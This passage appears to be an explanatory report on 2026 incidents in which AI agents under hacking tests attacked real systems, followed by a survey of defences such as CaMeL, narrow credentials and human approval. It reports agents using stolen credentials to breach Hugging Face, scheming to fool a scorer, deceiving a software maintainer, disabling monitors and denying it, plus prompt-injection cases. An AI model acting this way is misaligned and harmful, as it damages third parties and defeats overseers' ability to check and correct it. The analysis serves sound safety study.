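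According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Less than 13 hours after their first command on a worker, they had administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. The hazards were therefore a data leak and privilege escalation in the narrow sense.

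The agents used other organisations' systems during the attack. They stored stolen material in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI found no further effect on the unnamed company, and Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, although OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

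### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the test's designers had unintentionally included some ExploitGym tasks in which the named weakness cannot yield the flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without hacking. They could simply have submitted these, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

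The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the record of their actions would be checked a second time, and that any flag obtained by a shortcut would be rejected. OpenAI had never set up this second check, but much of the agents' joint work was an attempt to fool it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

METR based this account on the agents' messages and the reasoning text they generated before acting. It classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping the group. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

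OpenAI's report and early press accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), give a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. The difference matters because a model that studies the scorer to fool it is attacking the way its developer checks its work, rather than cheating on a test by copying an answer.

The agents also had enough information to know their limits. Their instructions allowed them to use only the named weakness, and METR found agents stating in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. It found none that mistook the attack for part of the task. One agent acknowledged the limit and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack took part in it.

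A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen credentials. A third, which had gained access to someone's email account, asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent complied. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

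METR describes the weaknesses of its account at length. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

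### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some early warning signs of the problem and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but the activity continued |
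| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the software service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weak points and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
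| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

The decision to restart the test on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI knew by then that agents taking this test had probably seized control of an internal service, because its staff had traced the June alert to them. It blocked the known weak points before restarting, but this was safe only if the agents could not find another, and they began to do so the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time how significant the messages between agents were. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

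The same events show that, by the end of June, the agents had repeatedly looked for ways around blocks, whether the task was a hacking test or, in one case in May, filling in a spreadsheet. Evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack therefore also makes it harder to call the attack a freak result of one bad configuration.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of test sessions that OpenAI's disclosure prompted. The intrusions at three organisations occurred in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

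The agents were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden information. Anthropic ran the tests with an outside partner, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies that left the test environment connected to the internet.

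The operators' share of the fault is clearer here than at OpenAI, because they had also given the agents false information. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that the instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not limit where the agents could search, so a real company's server would have looked like part of the exercise. Breaking into it would have been acceptable if everything the agents had been told was true. By the test used earlier for agent misbehaviour, the first intrusion was therefore an error rather than a sign of a misaligned aim.

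That reasoning stops working once an agent concludes that its target is real. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop describes how the three models involved reacted to signs that it was:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking them.
- Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but decided that a system date in 2026 proved it was in a simulation.
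- An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Opus 4.7's behaviour fits a misaligned aim, because it continued the attack after losing the belief that had made it acceptable. Mythos 5 made an error, but a suspiciously convenient one, because the date was poor evidence for its conclusion and that conclusion let it carry on. The research model behaved properly once it understood where it was.

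Ranking the models on this basis would be rash, because they met different systems in different runs and the signs may have been clearer in some than in others. The low rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, would measure the models' restraint only if every run had offered a way into a real system, but Anthropic describes the open connection as a mistake in particular test environments.

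### A test with deliberate internet access

Lu and Bengio report that the UK AI Security Institute, in a case that involved no faulty connection, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking so that it could measure the agents' full ability. One agent, which was supposed to attack a simulated target, found a real public software project with a similar name and submitted malicious code to it, to try to get systems connected to the target to install it later.

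A project maintainer had to approve the change. The agent created false online identities to make the change appear to have independent support, and sent the maintainer misleading messages urging acceptance. It kept pressing for approval even after the harmful code was discovered. If the plan had worked, it could have harmed anyone who installed the software, and the agent had already deceived a member of the public.

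Lu and Bengio classify the agent's conduct as deception and specification gaming, but they also fault the test for letting it open accounts and contact real people, and for leaving the boundaries of the exercise unclear. The agent seems to have treated the project as part of its assignment, but their account does not settle whether it thought the maintainer was real or simulated. If it thought the maintainer was simulated, lying was arguably within the rules of a hacking exercise, but if it recognised that the maintainer was real, no reasonable reading of the task allowed what it did.

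The institute's choice to allow internet access was defensible, because a test without it would not measure what agents can do online. But the institute could have told the agent which systems and people were part of the test, and blocked messages to any others. Its mistake was therefore in how it defined the task and limited the agent's tools, while Anthropic's was in the internet connection itself.

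### Access and the decision to continue

Other organisations, including Meta, have reported similar events, and one case involved a government statistics portal. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) reviewed 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In 20, the environment allowed the forbidden action to take effect. In 13, the agents continued when they could have stopped, and five reports lacked information on whether the agents had tried to stop.

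Those counts seem to favour blaming the operators because organisations are much more likely to report an intrusion that succeeded than one their defences blocked. Nearly every reported case will therefore involve defences that failed. The 13 cases are more informative, because an incident can become public even if the agent did not carry on.

Bouke separates the two contributions with a formula. At each step of a task, the chance that an agent causes an effect outside its limits is

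*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that it attempts something forbidden and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If either is zero, nothing happens. A mistaken internet connection raises *b*, which explains how the Claude models could reach real companies. It does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued and the research model stopped, because that is a difference in *a*.

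However, the formula can't be used to divide the blame, because the operator also influences *a*. An agent with a feasible task has less reason to look for a forbidden route. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

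Bouke's model shows why impossible tasks matter so much. Suppose an agent works until it finishes the task, gives up and reports the problem, or breaks out of its limits. If these outcomes have constant chances *s*, *g* and *e* at each step, the chance that the run ends in a break-out is *e* / (*s* + *g* + *e*). The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Finish (*s*) | Stop and report (*g*) | Break out (*e*) | Runs that end in a break-out |
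|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Impossible task | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Impossible task, agent readier to stop | 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The agent's chance of breaking out at each step is the same in all three rows. It breaks out 11 times as often on the impossible task because the run is so unlikely to end any other way. An operator can avoid this by removing impossible tasks, and a developer can largely avoid it by training the model to stop. Both failed in the Hugging Face case.

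The number of agents also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at about the same time, and small chances add up, as they do with repeated attacks on a filter. If each of 20,000 independent agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a way out, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. With a message board, that agent could share its way out with all the others. But small chances can't explain why most of the agents on the board then joined the attack.

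Experiments suggest that the set-up strongly affects what agents attempt. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which encourage it to stay within bounds. Bouke cites a test called ImpossibleBench, in which models cheated on 54% of impossible tasks but on only 9% when they could flag the task for a human instead.

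These results are good evidence that the agents were not bound to attack something. They also show how much the agents' restraint depended on reminders. METR's transcripts show that agents knew without a reminder that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this knowledge did not change what most of them did.

### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed records of millions of attempts at tasks, from past training and test runs, to find where this behaviour came from. It found that cheating and forbidden probing of the surroundings had both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

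In one of its examples, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that gave it no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. In both cases, training rewarded the agent, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

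The messages between agents arose in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels instead, and the training reinforced this too. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious violations, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

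At least in OpenAI's case, there is little need to choose between blaming misaligned agents and blaming careless operators. The research model tended to get around obstacles by forbidden means, which is a form of misalignment, because OpenAI had rewarded it for doing so. Some of those rewards came from tasks that OpenAI had set up badly. The company says that technical faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that OpenAI knew its models would keep meeting such tasks.

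Calling the agents misaligned therefore doesn't clear OpenAI, which trained the model, built the test and decided to restart it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But a company can be negligent without meaning harm, and The Record expected the case to raise questions of liability.

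Responsibility is harder to divide when separate organisations do the training and the testing. Anthropic trained the Claude models but shared the testing with Irregular, and the UK institute designed its own test. It then matters a good deal whether the agent would have stayed within its limits if the tester had stated them clearly.

### Persistence or a wish to evade control

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to persistence. It had trained the research model to keep working for long periods, and found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The harder the task and the longer an agent worked on it, the more likely it was to turn to the message board and the attack. On this account, the agents broke rules to get a passing score, and had no separate aim of escaping human control.

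Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack on its systems, saw it in much the same way. He told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored. METR's findings on deception also fit this view. At least a fifth of the agents in its sample were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials, but in the reasoning METR saw, their target was the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. The clearest signs were misleading labels that made malicious changes at Hugging Face look like routine tests.

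Persistence does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Many risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some appear to have ended their runs by doing so. An agent concerned only with its own score would not do that. Some of these agents had concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to METR that the agents' training in teamwork may also have contributed, but METR's inquiry did not cover training.

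An agent that has no wish to evade control may still do so. A scorer and a security monitor are both forms of oversight, and an agent that deceives whatever blocks its task will deceive a monitor that gets in the way. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader commenting on a copy of the post suggests that the problem may be simpler, because hiding information can be useful to a system that is trying very hard to finish its task. The two opinions are compatible, since a very determined agent can be dangerous without any other motive.

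The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two later cases that are harder to interpret, both from internal coding work at OpenAI in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the company's security team while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat service, and treated this as permission to turn off the alerts. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

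The first agent may have applied an instruction too literally, since a security alert sent by chat is a kind of message. The second may have dropped the monitor by accident, and its denial may have been the kind of false report that agents also make about harmless work. As far as the account shows, neither agent faced an impossible task, so the explanation that fits the Hugging Face attack fits these cases less well. OpenAI said it had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. It did not yet know whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or particularly prone to evading monitoring.

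### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Rerunning the same model with one condition changed at a time would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could give it solvable and impossible versions of a task, with and without an explicit limit, and with and without a way to report a problem. If break-outs nearly disappeared whenever the task was solvable and the limit was clear, the operators' choices would explain most of the harm. If the model kept breaking out even when it could finish the task by permitted means, the fault would lie mainly in what it had learned.

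Bouke describes one such experiment, in which other researchers did 1,800 runs. Agents had effects outside their limits only when the limits were weakened and the environment gave them an opportunity. The effects disappeared when the researchers restored the limits. This result supports the operators' critics, but the experiment did not include the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. METR could not query that model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and also barred its own researchers from using it. The precaution was sensible, but it means the most important experiment, one on that model, has not been done.

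For the Anthropic cases, researchers could give each Claude model the same series of clues that a target is real and record when, if ever, it stops. That would show whether the newest model is more careful or just saw clearer clues in those cases. The result would be more convincing if the models could not tell they were being tested.

Testing for a tendency to evade monitoring requires a different comparison. Agents sometimes leave parts out by mistake when they copy or repair code, so carelessness is enough to explain missing monitoring software if they drop it about as often as other parts of similar size and complexity. Dropping it much more often, especially when it does not interfere with their work, would show the tendency OpenAI is looking for.

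Better records of ordinary tests would help too. Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agent safety and found that 87 recorded whether agents had broken a limit or a specification. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate result, and 20 recorded both. Most of these tests therefore cannot show whether a model with a low rate of violations respects its limits or runs out of time. Logs would also have to include forbidden attempts that the environment blocked, because otherwise an agent that was stopped looks the same as one that never tried.

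Some questions require access to a developer's training records. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered none of these questions, so no outsider has yet checked OpenAI's account of what its training rewarded, although much of that account is unflattering to the company.

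## Whether limits on access and human approval contain all three failures

An operator can limit the damage an agent does without knowing why it fails. If the wholesaler's agent can open only one customer's file at a time, a single failure cannot expose other customers' files, whether the agent misjudges a request, obeys a planted instruction or gets a bad result from a tool. People who favour such limits argue that they make the cause of a failure matter little.

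A short formula captures the argument. If *p* is the chance of a failure from one cause and *L* is the average loss when it happens, the expected loss from all three causes is

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃

with one term each for agent misbehaviour, external manipulation and tool malfunction. Training a model to resist planted text mainly lowers *p*₂. Cutting the agent's access from 2,000 customer files to one makes the largest possible leak 2,000 times smaller in every term. But a limit helps only with the harms it blocks, and each of the main measures misses some.

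### Credentials, recovery and backups

A narrow credential applies the rule of least privilege. When the bakery signs in to ask about an invoice, for example, the harness can obtain a credential that opens only the bakery's file. Khoo and colleagues sort ARC's recommended controls into three levels, and they put minimum permissions for access tokens in the top level, the "cardinal" controls that every organisation must adopt.

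A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours. The thief in the Drift case used stolen tokens for at least ten days. If the tokens had expired after an hour, the thief would have had to keep returning for new ones, giving Salesloft more chances to notice. But early expiry does little against an agent that is already at work, as at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

Operators can also make actions reversible. With soft deletion, a system hides a deleted file for some days before erasing it. Mail software can hold an outgoing message for ten minutes so someone can cancel it. ARC's register lists soft deletion or keeping old versions of files as a cardinal control against accidental deletion, and puts human approval of destructive changes one level lower. That order makes sense because an operator can restore a file even if nobody anticipated the mistake.

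A backup protects data only if the agent cannot delete it too, so it should be in a separate account whose credentials are stored where the agent cannot search. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's orders, and neither backups nor soft deletion can undo a leak.

### An email task under CaMeL

These measures still let an attacker misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by separating the text an agent reads from the decisions about what it does. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without receiving any untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted text but cannot call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

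Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper types, "Find the accountant's address in the latest email from Hale & Sons and send her their May invoice." The task resembles an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, in which an agent looks up Bob's email address in a message channel and writes to him. CaMeL would handle the bookkeeper's request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, with one line for each action: fetch the email, extract the address, fetch the invoice, send it.
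2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it under a name such as "message". The privileged model can refer to "message" in its program but does not see the contents.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return a single email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. The address came from an outside email. The invoice came from the wholesaler's database, and its permitted readers are the wholesaler's staff and the bakery's registered address.
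5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose Peter Hahn has put a line in the bakery's email that tells the agent to forward every invoice to him and delete the originals. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no code that forwards or deletes anything. The worst the model can do is return Hahn's address instead of the accountant's. The program would then send the May invoice to Hahn, unless the wholesaler has a policy that invoices may go only to their permitted readers.

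The same policy would block emails to the accountant, because her address is not on the list either. The interpreter tracks where an address came from but cannot verify that it is the right one. The wholesaler has to decide whether to refuse such emails or require the bookkeeper's approval, and somebody has to write a rule for each tool that can send data out.

David C finds that the model itself lacks a boundary between instructions and data, and CaMeL adds one around the model. Training can still make the quarantined model harder to fool, but the plan does not depend on that training.

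### Fewer successful attacks and fewer completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the standard test that uses planted instructions, and agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss of performance in teams where one agent, the orchestrator, gives work to several others. The study ran five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. The restrictions seem to reduce performance less in stronger models, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

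Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixes the plan before it reads the data. If the bakery's latest email says only "the address is in my message of 3 May", an ordinary agent can open that message, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model has already written a branch for that case. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

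To test security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The success rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

All the remaining attacks exploited the same gap, which the researchers also showed in a separate demonstration. They asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants over a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the orchestrator both followed their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted text, in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the email to its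 plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The orchestrator writes something like "Send the provided content to the recipient" and passes the content in a form hidden from the next agent's privileged model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the five models. The share of completed AssetOpsBench tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

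The zero is weaker evidence for CaMeL than it seems, because GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. The attacks were evidently too weak to test the newest models. The researchers also ran the tests without any data policies, so the results don't show how well a rule about permitted readers would work or how many legitimate emails it would block. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design the original CaMeL. The better reason to trust the approach is that planted text cannot add a step to a plan that the privileged model wrote without seeing that text.

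### Each measure against each failure

The table applies the main measures to the three failure modes.

| Measure | Agent misbehaviour | External manipulation | Tool malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Block actions outside the task, but not mistakes within it | Limit what an attacker can reach, and for how long | Limit the use of a stolen token, but do not correct a wrong result |
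| Separating untrusted text from decisions | Little help, because the planning model can misread a genuine request | Strong protection against planted instructions | No help, and a fixed plan may carry on with bad data |
| Tracking where data may flow | Blocks some messages to the wrong person | Blocks theft through a permitted tool, if the policy covers it | Fails if the record behind the label is wrong |
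| Reversible actions | Undo deletions and changes, but not leaks | The same, unless the attacker can also make the deletion permanent | The same, if someone notices in time |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Restore lost data | Restore lost data | Restore lost data, but may contain the same false record |
| Human approval | Catches mistakes that the reviewer can see | Weak if the attacker can influence what the reviewer sees | Weak if the reviewer sees the same false record |

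No measure covers a whole row. Narrow credentials come closest, but they cannot stop a wrong action that the task permits. In GovTech's example, an agent refunds every complaint. If the operator capped each refund at £200, the agent could still pay out £100,000 over 500 complaints without exceeding its permissions. A daily limit on the total would reduce the loss, but it would also stop genuine refunds on a busy day. CaMeL would not help, because there is no planted text to ignore and each refund goes to the customer who asked for it.

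Rules about data can fail in a different way, because they depend on accurate records. In the bakery example with the faulty lookup, an interpreter that took its labels from the database would list Hahn as a permitted reader of the bakery's documents, and the policy would allow the email. A narrow credential for Hahn's own file would fail for the same reason.

Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a related problem in their tests. An agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The orchestrator's program, written in advance, continued as if the data were right. Permissions and data labels don't check whether a result is accurate, but operators can reduce such errors by having the software compare the result with the request, for example by checking the dates or the customer's name on the invoice.

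The enforcing software can also fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues, who found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes misses data's indirect influence on a value. Suppose a program sets an order's priority to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" if an email complains of a delay. If the email has no complaint, the interpreter skips the line that makes the change, and "normal" may keep its trusted label even though the email determined the priority. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it extends the same interpreter. Garby and colleagues also found that the original CaMeL could leak information when it retried a failed plan, because private data can affect whether a policy blocks a step. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying.

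These flaws are narrow, and programmers can correct them. But a guarantee about a design may not hold for the program that implements it. In 2026, for example, agents under test reached the internet through flaws and mistaken settings in the laboratories' sandboxes.

### Human approval

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so its policies are poorly suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must not disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. Under CaMeL, the agent might spend an hour analysing an alert before finding that its plan has no approval step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the agent uses any tool. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks the rule. If it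 finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the path and revises the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

CaMeLoT can verify that a plan includes an approval step, but not that the person who approves has understood the request. Microsoft's red team found human approval easier to get around than any other safeguard. The team recommends treating the approval screen as a security control and changing several aspects of how most products design it.

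Software should split a compound action into its parts before showing it to a reviewer. Someone asked to approve "Tidy up the bakery's account" may not realise that it includes deleting 14 invoices. The software should also write the summary from the actual tool calls. If the agent writes it, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the reviewer reads. A fixed rule should decide when to ask for approval, because an attacker may be able to persuade a model that a particular step does not need it.

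Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect a lot of data. For example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A person who spends half a minute reviewing each action would work for 100 minutes a day and see one harmful action every five days, among 999 harmless ones. Few people could stay alert for that. If only ten actions a day are irreversible, and the harmful one is always among them, reviewing those ten takes five minutes a day and one in 50 is harmful. Operators should also monitor how often the agent asks for approval, since a sudden rise may mean that an attacker is trying to wear the reviewer down.

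The approval also has to come from the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash obtained confirmation from the wrong person before wiping its email set-up.

Even a well-designed screen would probably not have caught the faulty lookup, because the agent's tool calls were all proper. To catch it, the reviewer would have to open the attachment and notice the bakery's name. People sometimes open attachments, but a program could compare the name on every document with the recipient's.

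### Scoring an agent's risks

Few operators have the resources to apply every control to every agent. The ARC framework helps them choose which to apply. An organisation lists the risks that apply to an agent, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for each. It must then apply controls to every risk that reaches both minimums.

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this on a hypothetical research agent that clarifies a user's question, searches the web and writes a report. They find that 38 risks apply to it. The imaginary company sets minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks with 17 associated controls.

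Planted instructions on websites score 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because researchers have shown such attacks repeatedly and the attacker needs no access to the system. The recommended controls are to filter incoming text for attacks, to strip web content of characters that the software could treat as instructions, and to search through a structured service instead of copying whole pages. Overly broad permissions score 1 for both, because limits on access leave the agent with no restricted data to reach.

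Their other example is a coding agent that builds web applications for people who cannot program. It can run code, change files and manage systems, so 48 risks apply, and 25 of them are above the minimums. One is the deletion of files or database tables. It scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, since the agent works only in a test environment. The totals for the two examples are not directly comparable, because this company is more cautious and sets its minimum for likelihood at 3.

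The scores are judgements, and small differences between assessors could change the result substantially. The paper's appendix marks nine of the research agent's risks as relevant, but five of these have a likelihood of exactly 4, so an assessor who gave those five a 3 would drop more than half the list. The appendix also does not match the main text, so readers cannot retrace how Khoo and colleagues arrived at the ten risks listed there. The appendix contains 28 scored entries instead of 38, and only three of its nine relevant risks are among those ten. Two of the ten have numbers that do not exist in the published register, probably because the register's numbering changed after Khoo and colleagues wrote the example.

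Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. Several teams could start by scoring the same agent independently and comparing their lists. A harder test would be to check whether agents with the recommended controls cause fewer incidents.

The framework also requires organisations to assess the residual risk that remains after they apply the controls. Khoo and colleagues warn that a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that two capabilities can together create a risk that neither poses alone. Scoring risks one at a time can easily miss these combined risks. For example, if the company gave its research agent access to internal files, broad permissions would no longer deserve a score of 1, and planted instructions could do far more harm. If it also let the agent send email, all three of Willison's conditions for a leak would hold.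 The company would need to repeat the whole assessment whenever it added a tool.

### Singapore's guidance to operators

Singapore's government has put many of these measures into official guidance. In January 2026, the minister Josephine Teo launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to the digital development ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal governance framework written specifically for agentic AI.

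Operators should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. They should decide in advance which steps need human approval, test agents before use, restrict them to approved services and be open with users about what the agents do, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* adds that operators should give agents identities with defined permissions and work through how an attacker might compromise the agents, for example by poisoning their memory or misusing their tools.

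IMDA revised the framework in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the new version includes case studies and covers agents from outside suppliers, systems of several agents, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That bias is one reason an approval step can fail even without an attacker. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

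An operator can apply such guidance only to systems it controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that cause failures no single organisation's controls can address. For instance, the wholesaler can limit what its agent orders from a flour mill, but it cannot set the permissions of the mill's agent or decide who at the mill approves a delivery. The two companies would need to agree on common rules for that.
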